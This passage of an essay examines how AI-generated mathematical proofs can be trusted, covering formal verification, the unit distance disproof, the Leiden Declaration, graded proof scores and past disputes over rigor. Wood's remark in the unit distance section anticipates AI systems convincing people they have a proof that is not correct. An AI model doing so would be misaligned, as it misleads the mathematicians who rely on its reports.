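Klowden and Tao do not think such proofs should be excluded for lacking insight. They describe how mathematicians came to accept the four-color and Kepler proofs by changing what they asked of authors, who published code that others could run, moved the computations into separate, clearly stated lemmas, and added data for sanity checks. This brought the standard of proof closer to that of the natural sciences. Klowden and Tao expect something similar with AI, including tools that supply both a readable and a computer-checkable justification wherever a paper now says that a step is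 standard. If those tools work well, unreadable proofs could become a temporary problem.

### How theorems earn trust

A separate argument for human checking relies on many readers, none of whom has to verify the whole proof. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal verification would never do for software what proof does for mathematics. They thought people come to trust a theorem gradually, as they read the proof, explain it to colleagues, generalize it and use it in other work, all of which gives them chances to find a mistake. A long verification of a program gets no such attention because nobody wants to read it.

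This argument can accommodate mathematicians citing work they have not read, because De Millo and colleagues can allow most people to take a theorem on trust if enough others have used it without running into trouble. A more serious problem is that few theorems are tested in this way. *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages* (Koenig, 2014) cites their own remark that mathematicians publish hundreds of thousands of theorems a year, and that only a "tiny fraction" of these are ever understood and believed by many people in the field. Taken strictly, their argument leaves most of the human literature unverified too.

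The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the journal in his *Letter to the Editor*. In his notes on the letter, he says the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification, because it took the most naive advocates of verification as its opponents. The 1979 argument also relied on a practical obstacle that AI systems have since removed. It cited the three enormous volumes Bertrand Russell had needed to formalize the elementary facts of arithmetic.

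In their November 2026 sequel, DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. They write that a machine-checked proof provides a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and they raise three objections to relying on it.

DeMillo and Lipton begin with definitions. Euler found that the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube, for instance, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they settled which solids the formula covers. A proof assistant's kernel cannot start such an argument, because it takes the definitions as given. This is a good point, but DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report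 *FAILED*". Lean's acceptance of the Riemann hypothesis proof contradicts this.

Their second objection is that the proof checker also has to be checked. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that inspecting a program is not enough when the tools that compile it could be corrupt, and they point to soundness bugs found in Lean in the summer of 2026. They worry that one false result in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. The danger is real, but after somebody fixes a bug in a kernel, anyone can run all the old proofs through it again, and the ones that depended on the bug will fail. There is no comparable way to recheck the proofs approved by a referee who turns out to have been careless.

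The third objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct. One answer is that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a correct proof of it would be useful even if nobody could read it. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this answer and reply that nobody goes through the literature deleting the "if" clauses, and that a conditional theorem is valid either way. The theorem is indeed valid, but people can use its conclusion only once somebody has proved the condition.

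As a test, they also propose that a company whose AI has solved an important problem submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable ones. The company would then send someone to explain the result and answer questions. The Riemann hypothesis proof would have been hard to present this way in November, because Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it. It is unclear how much such a talk would verify. Thurston thought that most of the audience at an average mathematics colloquium gets little from it, and that some are lost within five minutes.

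### The unit distance conjecture

The best example of the human-checkable standard working on an AI proof is the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. It published the proof, an abridged record of the model's reasoning, and a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, along with the mathematicians' comments.

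The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. The point (0, 0), for example, has 12 grid points at distance 5, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−4, 3). If we shrink the grid by a factor of 5, every point away from the edge has 12 neighbors at distance 1. Choosing distances at which each point has more neighbors raises the total to about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra part of the exponent would do so with any construction. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances.

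If we treat the points as complex numbers, two of them are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The new proof uses larger systems of numbers, called number fields. In the fields it uses, each number can be represented as a complex number in f essentially different ways, and f can be as large as we like. The construction keeps numbers whose absolute value is at most R in all f representations. In the version by Alon and colleagues, with some letters changed, there are at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ unit distances, counting each pair twice, where

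A = 9R²/d² and B = πuR²/(4vd²).

Here d is a lower bound on the spacing of the points across the f representations, v measures how skewed their arrangement is, and uᶠ is a lower bound on the number of available differences that have absolute value 1 in every representation. The exponent is then at least log B / log A, which does not depend on f. This bound is greater than 1 when B is greater than A, which happens when u > 36v/π.

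So the proof needs infinitely many number fields where u is large compared with v. A theorem from the 1960s by Golod and Shafarevich provides fields in which v stays fixed while a chosen prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors. Combining these factors, with up to k copies from each pair, gives (k + 1)ᶠ products. These yield at least ((k + 1)/r²)ᶠ differences of absolute value 1, where r is a fixed number. Since k can be as large as we like, u can be too.

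Will Sawin had the idea of using one prime many times after reading the AI proof. The model had used many primes once each, which required a more delicate balance that Alon and colleagues call "unnecessarily subtle". They also traced ideas in the proof to earlier papers. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, noted that the AI paper had not properly cited closely related work, a fault that a proof checker's kernel would not detect.

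Other people soon built on the result. The exponent in the simplified proof is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised it to 1.014114. An online discussion of the best exponent, cited in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), began the day after the announcement. A week after the announcement, Senger released *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), which he had mostly worked on between 2015 and 2021, because so many people had become interested in the problem again. This is much what De Millo and colleagues had in mind, and it happened within days. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes".

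The nine authors did not each check the proof independently. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers vouched for the result's importance but relied on colleagues for the details. He wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof closely, but he would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if asked for a quick opinion.

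The proof was also unusually easy to check. Victor Wang observed that the final argument fits into a few pages for readers with some graduate training in number theory, and that people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. Wood warned that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

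*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a later formal version of 14,831 lines of Lean and mentions another of about 33,000. Both assume the two older results used to supply the number fields, without proving them in Lean. The shorter version's team compared the statements of those two results with the published sources by hand. So neither version meets the formal standard for the full theorem, and the result still rests partly on human checking.

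### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Two weeks after the unit distance announcement, a working group that grew out of a conference in the Netherlands published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and by late November it had 4,445 signatories. The declaration treats both certainty and understanding as purposes of proof. It also says that understanding an argument should not, in principle, require proprietary knowledge or equipment.

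The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". It holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of what they publish, even when a machine found the argument. It calls for results to appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements. It also says professional organizations should hold automated results to standards that fit the risks. These standards might include human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification when appropriate, or outside review before submission.

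This is closer to the human-checkable standard than to the formal one, since a named person has to answer for each result. But it doesn't require experts to understand every proof, and because it says "might", each organization can choose its own rules. Jeremy Avigad's institute at Carnegie Mellon endorsed the declaration and called its recommendations "intentionally modest". Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that the drafters struggled to find wording that satisfied everyone. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the blogger profbachman likes the declaration's account of what mathematicians value but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to preserve those values.

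## The case for grading proofs in degrees

Under both the formal standard and the human-checkable standard, a proof is either verified or not. Until someone has done the checking, a proof with one careless inequality gets the same "not verified" label as a proof whose argument fails on the second page. A grade could help a mathematician decide which of OpenAI's October manuscripts to read.

Flawed proofs can also be very valuable. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes a story by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota about David Hilbert's collected papers, which had so many errors that the editors hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. In Rota's telling, the work took her three years, and she could fix every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. A strict yes-or-no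 rule would have rejected the papers she could repair as well as the one she couldn't.

The essay collects many such stories and concludes that wrong proofs of true theorems are much more common than accepted theorems that turn out to be false. The evidence is anecdotal, as the essay acknowledges, and it concerns proofs written by humans, so Riehl's doubts about repairing AI text apply here too.

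### Probabilistic proofs

Supporters of grading can also argue that proofs never give people complete certainty. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli coined the term "simil-proof", which Weatherall and Wolfson explain as an apparent proof with no obvious errors that may later turn out to be fallacious. A referee who reads a long informal proof and finds nothing wrong can be sure only that it is a simil-proof.

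In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) asks why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs, which leave a small chance of error even when carried out perfectly. His main example is a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin published in 1980. If a number n is not prime, more than three-quarters of the numbers below it are "witnesses", which have an easily tested property that shows n is not prime. If we test several smaller numbers at random and find no witness, n is almost certainly prime.

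Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, works out how confident we should be. If n is not prime, k random picks all miss the witnesses with probability at most 1/4ᵏ. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(n is not prime, given that it passed) ≤ (1/4ᵏ) × (the odds against n being prime before the test).

For example, about 1 in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime. For numbers of that size, the chance of error is at most about 1 in 1,500 after 10 picks and less than one in a billion after 20.

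Trial division, the old-fashioned way to prove that n is prime, tries dividing n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. Done perfectly, it leaves no doubt, but for a large n it takes vastly more arithmetic than Rabin's test, and each division is another chance to make a mistake. Fallis argues that the probabilistic proof can therefore be more reliable. Mathematicians found a much faster deductive test in 2002, but he points out that they still count trial division as a proof, so reliability can't be what distinguishes deductive proofs from probabilistic ones. Understanding can't distinguish them either, since many accepted proofs provide little of it. In an earlier mailing-list post, *more on probabilistic proofs* (1998), he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish results confirmed by probabilistic proofs.

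Easwaran replies that readers of such a proof have to trust its author. The printed proof is a list of numbers that are not witnesses, and a dishonest author could have searched for them instead of picking them at random. This is a good reason not to print the list in a journal, although readers can avoid the problem by running the test with their own random numbers. Anyone who grades a long AI proof by spot checks should likewise choose the steps to check without input from the system that wrote it.

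Yacin Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* raises another objection. If people could know that a number is prime from a probabilistic proof alone, they could also know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose, which most philosophers deny. A grade avoids this objection if it expresses only a degree of confidence.

The bigger problem with using Rabin's test to defend grades is that the test has a proved bound on its error rate. Easwaran contrasts it with the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. No counterexample has been found among the first several million numbers, but nobody can say how likely that would be if the conjecture were false. A mark of 6 out of 7 is more like the evidence for Goldbach, unless someone has measured how often proofs with that mark are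 correct.

### Theorems with a price

Fallis asked why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs. Zeilberger (1993), in *Theorems for a Price*, predicted that they would come to accept such proofs because full certainty would cost too much.

His example came from his own work on identities, such as formulas for sums of binomial coefficients. His method turns an identity in a variable n into a system of linear equations and proves the identity by showing that the system has a solution. Solving the system for all n at once can be extremely slow, but solving it for one value, such as n = 7, is much faster. The system has more equations than unknowns, so it is unlikely to have a solution by accident. If it has one for several values of n, the identity is almost certainly true, and checking those values takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a full proof.

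Zeilberger used the term "semi-rigorous mathematics" for mathematics that accepts results without complete certainty. He imagined a paper from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability greater than 0.99999, and that establishing it with certainty would cost $10 billion. Other mathematicians could rely on such a theorem if they stated this price. A theorem deduced from two priced results would have a price equal to the sum of theirs.

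Doubts add up in much the same way. If two results each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 2 in 100,000. That risk is harmless, but with 50,000 such results it can be as high as 1 in 2. Fallis accepts the point but replies that it also applies to deductive proofs, since they can be wrong too.

The mathematician George Andrews admired Zeilberger's theorems but was scathing about the prediction. In his reply (listed under Zeilberger and Andrews, *Theorems for a price*), he wrote that there is "not one scintilla of evidence" for it in Zeilberger's work. He wanted to see computer-discovered identities that mattered elsewhere in mathematics and were too complicated for the algorithm to prove.

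So far, AI has mostly helped Andrews's side. Zeilberger expected certainty to become more and more expensive, but AI systems have made formal proofs of some hard theorems much cheaper. He wrote that paying for absolute certainty about an identity would be a waste of money unless it was known to imply the Riemann hypothesis, which now has a formal proof. In a reply to De Toffoli on his website, Zeilberger conceded that she was right about "tomorrow" but stood by his prediction for "the day after tomorrow".

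### Marks from 0 to 7

Mathematical olympiads have long graded proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. A marking scheme for each problem lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to show that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d once n is a large enough odd number. For instance, if k = 2 and n = 101, the base is 202 and 101² = 50 × 202 + 101, so the digits are 50 and 101.

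The marking scheme gives one point for a formula for each digit. Later parts of the solution use this formula, so a gap there can lose points in those parts too. Ospanov and colleagues followed the same principle when they planted errors in correct solutions, deducting more points for errors in fundamental steps. Two experts then graded the altered solutions, and their marks differed by at most one point 85% of the time.

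Research problems are harder to grade because there may be no official solution to compare with. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, adapted the 0-to-7 scale for six open problems in optimization. They used it to compare PACE, an AI system that develops conjectures and proofs together, with simpler ways of prompting the same model:

| Mark | What the submission achieves | Example from the six problems |
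|---|---|---|
| 0 | No confirmed result that addresses the problem | None of the 18 submissions |
| 1–2 | Some correct observations, with the problem still unresolved | Reproducing a known rate of communication between computers |
| 3–4 | A substantial partial result that lacks an essential part | A lower bound that leaves a logarithmic factor unexplained |
| 5–6 | The core result, with local gaps that someone could repair | A new convergence rate, with loose ends about startup and output |
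| 7 | A complete and correct answer | The slowest possible convergence of BFGS, a standard minimization method |

The marks are not evenly spaced. Going from 4 to 5 requires establishing the core result, while going from 6 to 7 may only require tidying up. Two proofs that each score 3 are not worth as much as one that scores 6, so averaging the marks can be misleading.

### A score built from claims

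For theorems that already have published proofs, Miao and colleagues use a more detailed score. They took 51 results from 24 papers and divided each proof into between 6 and 17 checkpoints, with weights that add up to 100. A checkpoint has two supporting claims and one central claim. A model grader gives each claim a grade:

- 4 for a complete and correct derivation
- 3 for a derivation with a minor local gap
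- 2 for valid progress with a necessary step unproved
- 1 for a relevant attempt that contains an error
- 0 for no derivation of the claim

A claim that relies on a weaker one loses credit too. If the earlier claim has a grade of 3, the later one can get at most 3. If the earlier grade is below 3, the later one can get at most 2. With these adjusted grades, the score is

Q = max(0, Σ wⱼ(gⱼ₁ + gⱼ₂ + gⱼ₃)/12 − D).

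Here wⱼ is the weight of checkpoint j, and gⱼ₁, gⱼ₂ and gⱼ₃ are the adjusted grades of its three claims. D is the total deduction for gaps not already reflected in the grades, with 3 points deducted for a minor gap, 10 for a major gap and 30 for a fatal gap.

Suppose a proof has two checkpoints, a lemma with weight 30 and a separate estimate with weight 70. In the lemma, the two supporting claims get 4 and 2 out of 4, and the central claim gets 4. The central claim relies on the one graded 2, so its grade falls to 2. The lemma therefore earns 30 × (4 + 2 + 2)/12 = 20 points. Every claim in the estimate gets 4, so the estimate earns all 70. A minor gap elsewhere takes off 3 points, so the final score is 87.

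This looks like an excellent result, but if the theorem needs the lemma, the proof has not established the theorem. The deductions are also lenient. A proof whose only flaw is a fatal gap not counted in the grades would score 70.

Miao and colleagues allow for this by separately asking whether the argument proves the theorem. PACE's average score was 75.16, but it completely proved only 20 of the 51 results.

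### Labels for the kind of checking

The scales above try to measure the quality of a proof. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, instead propose that papers in information theory say who or what has checked the reasoning. They define four levels:

- A-0: Neither human experts nor a proof assistant have completely checked the essential reasoning.
- A-1: The authors or qualified collaborators have checked all of it.
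- A-2: A qualified expert who played no part in producing the proof has checked it.
- A-3: A proof assistant has checked a formal version.

A separate scale grades any computations a proof needs. N-0 means the proof needs none, N-1 means there is ordinary numerical evidence, and N-2 means there is a rigorous certificate. N-3 means someone has independently rerun the certificate or connected it to a formal proof.

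A recent result about the deletion channel best shows why there are two scales. The channel is a model of a communication line that loses some bits, and the receiver doesn't know which ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to estimate how much information such a channel can carry, to within a hundredth of a bit. The computations come with rigorous certificates, so they rate N-2. But the agents also wrote the argument that connects the computations to the channel, and Papailiopoulos said that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer a rating of A-0 for the reasoning and treat the result as provisional.

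Under their weakest-link rule, the weakest indispensable part determines the overall assessment. This is much stricter than a sum like the PACE score, where a strong section can make up for a weak one. The weakest-link rule is better for deciding whether to believe a theorem, while a sum is better for deciding whether a proof has enough good material to be worth repairing.

The levels would be useful only if authors reported what they had checked. Tian and Narayanan classified 24 recent results and could not assign a level to 9 of them from the public record. In several cases, the authors had accepted responsibility for the paper without saying that they had verified the whole argument.

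The numbering can also mislead. A-3 sounds better than A-2, but Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that they have no separate level for whether someone has checked statement fidelity. An A-0 proof is unchecked, but it may be entirely correct.

### Can one bad step sink everything?

Many mathematicians would object that a theorem is either proved or not. If step 40 of a 100-step proof is false and every later step depends on it, the 99 good steps don't prove 99% of the theorem, and they may not prove anything of interest.

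High marks for individual steps can also hide a high risk of failure. Suppose a proof has 100 necessary steps and each one is independently right with probability 0.99. The probability that they are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, note that even with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, a proof with more than 700 steps probably contains a mistake. They trace this worry back to the philosopher David Hume. A grader who marked each step of such a proof would still expect it to score about 99.9%.

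The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often come in groups, because one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. If 1% of the steps are wrong in a set of 1,000 proofs of 100 steps each, there are 1,000 wrong steps. If these errors are independent, about 370 proofs have none. If every flawed proof contains ten of them, 900 proofs have none. The chance that a whole proof is right can therefore vary widely even when the error rate per step is the same.

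A proof can also reach the same claim by more than one route, as Viteri and DeDeo point out. With a 1% error rate per step, a chain of 100 steps fails with probability 0.63. If those steps instead form two independent 50-step arguments for the same conclusion, the probability that both fail is (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)² ≈ 0.16.

They then modelled how confidence spreads through the network of claims in 48 formal proofs and four older texts. With a 1% error rate per step, average confidence in the conclusion was above 0.9 in every case. But the model describes how people become convinced, and people can be convinced of false things. One of the four older texts was Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy laid out like a geometry book, and average confidence in its conclusion was 0.906.

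Many wrong steps are also repairable, as Taussky-Todd found with Hilbert's papers. If four out of five errors in the 100-step proof are repairable, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls to 0.002. The probability that the proof has no fatal error is then 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, though the probability that it is correct as written is still 0.37. The four-out-of-five figure is invented, and the real share may be much lower for AI proofs.

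The most convincing reply is that people can use a grade without believing the theorem. Fallis compares probabilistic evidence with circumstantial evidence in medieval courts. Blood on someone's clothes could help a court decide who was likely to be guilty, but convicting that person of a capital crime required a confession or two eyewitnesses. Similarly, mathematicians use Rabin's test to find numbers worth trying to prove prime. A referee can use grades to find the most promising manuscripts, or the weakest part of one, and still require a stricter check before believing the theorem.

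### Progress and confidence

A grade can measure how much of a proof someone has completed, or how confident we should be that the theorem is true. These two measures can differ widely. Easwaran wrote in 2009 that most mathematicians were quite convinced of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody had a proof. The attempts of the time would have earned very few points under a marking scheme. Conversely, a long and mostly correct proof that fails at the decisive step may earn a lot of credit while giving us little reason to believe its conclusion.

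Even as a measure of progress, a single score may not show how much of a proof is finished. Miao and colleagues describe a proof with four independent checkpoints of equal weight. It scores 50 if it completes two and does nothing on the others. It also scores 50 if every checkpoint is missing a necessary step, even though none is complete. In their tests, two of PACE's proofs received similar scores, 54.67 and 56.00, but the first had completed no checkpoints, while the second had completed checkpoints worth 46% of the total weight.

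The choice of measure can change which system looks better. QED, another AI system for writing proofs, had an average score of 62.22, compared with 59.25 for prompting its underlying model once. But QED completely proved 9 of the 51 results, while the single prompt proved 11. A mathematician looking for drafts to repair might prefer QED, but one who wanted finished proofs would have done better with the single prompt. Developers who use grades as rewards in training also have to choose between these measures.

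## How standards of rigor differ between mathematical communities

Both the human-checkable standard and a marking scheme rely on experts to decide whether a gap matters, which works best when experts agree. Azzouni's account of rigor assumes that they usually do, and several researchers have tested this assumption by asking mathematicians to judge short arguments.

### An argument that divided 109 mathematicians

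Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The argument derived ∫ x⁻¹ dx = ln x + c by swapping a limit and an integral. They told the mathematicians that its author had submitted it to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal.

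A version with definite integrals shows the idea. For any power k other than −1, and any x > 0,

∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1).

As k approaches −1, the right side approaches ln x, while tᵏ approaches 1/t. So the integral of 1/t from 1 to x is ln x, provided that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. The two can differ. For example, a function that equals n between 0 and 1/n, and 0 everywhere else, has integral 1 for every n, but as n grows it tends to 0 at every point, and the integral of 0 is 0. Swapping the limit and the integral is valid in the calculus argument, but the text that the mathematicians read did not explain why.

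Only 29 of the mathematicians surveyed (27%) judged the argument valid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. Inglis and colleagues then told all the participants that another mathematician had criticized the swap. More than 80% thought the criticism reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said it did not make the argument invalid, so they had not simply overlooked the missing step.

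*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) lists three reasons why mathematicians disagree about a proof: standards change over time, some readers are more competent than others, and people make mistakes. None of these explains the participants' disagreement well. The participants were all active researchers at the same time, the mathematics was elementary, and most stood by their verdict after hearing about the gap. They probably differed over what an author is allowed to leave out.

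This disagreement is narrower than it looks from the numbers. The theorem is standard, and most participants agreed that the swap was open to question. The experiment also used a single argument and asked for a yes or no. Some who answered "invalid" might have chosen "minor revisions" if offered it, so a graded verdict could have brought the two sides closer.

Two smaller studies, Weber (2008) and Inglis and Alcock (2012), found disagreement over even simpler material. Both used two arguments about whole numbers that Annie and John Selden, both former research mathematicians, had prepared for students. The Seldens thought the first was plainly valid and the second plainly had a gap. Of the 20 mathematicians in the two studies, 14 accepted the first and 12 rejected the second.

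### Where mathematicians agree

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. Two were typical textbook proofs, one was a picture, one relied on a computer, and one only checked examples. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, 62% accepted the computer-assisted argument and 39% accepted the picture. More than 98% agreed that the textbook arguments were proofs and that the list of examples was not. The participants also knew that colleagues might disagree with them about the computer-assisted argument and the picture.

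Nearly everyone agrees on a core of arguments, at least when the steps are standard and the author has written them out. Research papers and AI proofs often fall outside this core.

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos found that mathematicians were significantly more persuaded by a picture when a passage described it (*On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*). A language model can supply such a passage for any picture. In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof*, most of nine mathematicians were more critical of an argument when they believed a student had written it. Riehl wants a stricter rule for AI text, and some readers may already apply one without saying so.

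Davies and colleagues also asked 45 mathematicians and 130 undergraduates to explain, in at most 40 words, what mathematicians mean by proof. A separate group of 29 mathematicians compared the answers in pairs, and their preferences were consistent enough to produce a reliable ranking. Mathematicians therefore seem to share an idea of what a proof is, even though they disagree about particular proofs.

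*Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) explains these differences by how mathematicians learn their standards. In principle, an argument is valid if it could be derived from axioms, but in practice mathematicians rely mostly on social processes such as peer review and seminars. Hardly anyone writes down the standards for these processes, so mathematicians learn them by doing mathematics, and two people who define proof the same way can still pick up different habits.

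Mathematicians also differ in how much checking they want before they use a theorem. *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs* (Dreher and Heinze, 2018) surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a leading research institute in Germany. A minority accepted a theorem only after checking its proof step by step themselves. The rest split almost evenly between those who relied more on their own partial checks and those who relied more on journals and colleagues. Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did. These are self-reports, and people may exaggerate how carefully they check.

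Mathematicians still disagree when they grade arguments on a scale. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed 180 mathematicians an informal argument that the digits of π include a million 7s in a row. Five found it 100% persuasive and 23 found it 0% persuasive. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein found widespread disagreement about how precise, intricate, useful and beautiful one proof was.

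### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Little depended on the verdicts in these experiments. In research, a whole field can build on a habit that outsiders would reject.

From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and other Italian geometers studied algebraic surfaces, the two-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. They often assumed without proof that a typical curve in a family behaves as expected, and that the number of solutions to a counting problem stays the same as the figures move.

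If we slide a line that crosses a circle at two points until it only touches the circle, the two points merge, and we have to count the remaining one twice to keep the total at two. If we slide the line further, it misses the circle, and we have to count two points with complex coordinates. Defining "count twice" correctly is much harder for more complicated shapes. In 1900, David Hilbert included the problem of finding a rigorous foundation for this kind of counting in his list of 23 problems.

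Some objections came from inside the school. In 1904, Enriques published a proof of an important theorem about families of curves on a surface. Severi later found a serious gap, and the two men quarreled for years over how to repair it. Henri Poincaré had meanwhile proved the result using analysis. A purely algebraic proof became possible only with the new foundations that Alexander Grothendieck developed around 1960.

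Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, surveyed the Italian school's results in a 1935 book and lost confidence in many of the proofs. He, Bartel van der Waerden and André Weil then rebuilt the subject on modern algebra. Most of the central results survived, including the classification of surfaces. Severi's claim that certain plane curves form a single irreducible family was true, but nobody had a valid proof until Joe Harris found one in 1986. Other claims of Severi's were false, including one about points on surfaces that David Mumford disproved in 1968.

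The school's errors were not unusual for the time. Weatherall and Wolfson repeat a joke that Solomon Lefschetz, who brought topology into algebraic geometry, never stated a false theorem or gave a correct proof. They see such mistakes as fruitful, and in Lefschetz's case they have a point. But readers who share an author's habits are less likely to notice the errors those habits cause. Experts in the field had read the Italian proofs and judged them correct, so the human-checkable standard would have accepted them.

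### The foundations of symplectic geometry

Symplectic geometry grew out of the mathematics of mechanics. One of its main problems, the Arnold conjecture, proposes a minimum number of points that must return to their starting positions under certain motions. Geometers try to prove it by counting the solutions of an equation, which is valid only if small changes to the equation don't change the count.

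The equation x² = 0 shows the difficulty. It has one solution, but x² = 0.01 has two and x² = −0.01 has no real ones. Mathematicians fix this by counting a solution as +1 where the graph crosses zero going up and −1 where it crosses going down. The two solutions of x² = 0.01 then cancel, so the count is 0 for both altered equations. In symplectic geometry, the solutions can have symmetries that make it impossible to find a suitable change that works everywhere at once. Geometers then have to change the equation separately on small patches and glue the patches together.

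In 1996, Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono, along with several other groups, announced general ways to glue patches together into a single space, and used them to prove a form of the Arnold conjecture. Other geometers built on these methods for more than a decade, often treating the gluing as a technical matter that somebody had already settled. In 2012, Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim publicly argued that nobody had settled it adequately. For instance, it was unclear whether the glued patches always formed a well-behaved space.

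Fukaya, Ono and two collaborators replied with more than 200 pages of details and maintained that the original approach was sound. Other mathematicians developed alternative foundations, and the version John Pardon published in 2016 gave another proof of the same form of the conjecture. The theorem therefore no longer depended on the papers of the 1990s, but mathematicians still disagreed about whether those papers had proved it. A grader using a marking scheme would have to decide whether the gluing was a minor local gap or an unproved necessary step, the same question that divided the two sides.

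### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The *abc* conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. For each sum, r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than r. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r = 30 and c is about r^1.43. The conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many sums have c larger than r raised to that exponent.

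In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in four papers totaling about 500 pages. The proof relied on a theory he had developed largely on his own, and few number theorists could follow it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed it with him in Kyoto for several days in March 2018 and concluded that it had an unfixable gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects, and Scholze and Stix argued that matching the copies consistently makes the crucial inequality too weak to be useful. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating as identical copies that it needs to keep distinct.

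The journal of Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. The dispute continued, and Scholze repeated the objection in a review the same year.

Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, suggests that this dispute may be a "deep disagreement", where both sides want the same thing but share no principle that could settle it. He defines such a disagreement as one in which one side's theory has key concepts with no match in the other's. He compares it to scientific revolutions, in which rival camps use different vocabularies.

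A formal proof might provide a principle both sides accept. Neither has proposed giving up ordinary logic, so if Mochizuki's supporters formalized Corollary 3.12 and a proof assistant's kernel accepted it, Scholze and Stix would have little left to object to. A failed attempt would settle much less, because his supporters could blame the people who did the formalizing. Weatherall and Wolfson wrote in 2024 that mathematicians almost never resolve such disputes by formalizing the argument. That was true when formalization took years, but AI has greatly reduced the work involved.

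The human-checkable standard gives no clear answer here, because experts who read the proof disagreed about whether it was correct.

### The proposal to label speculative work

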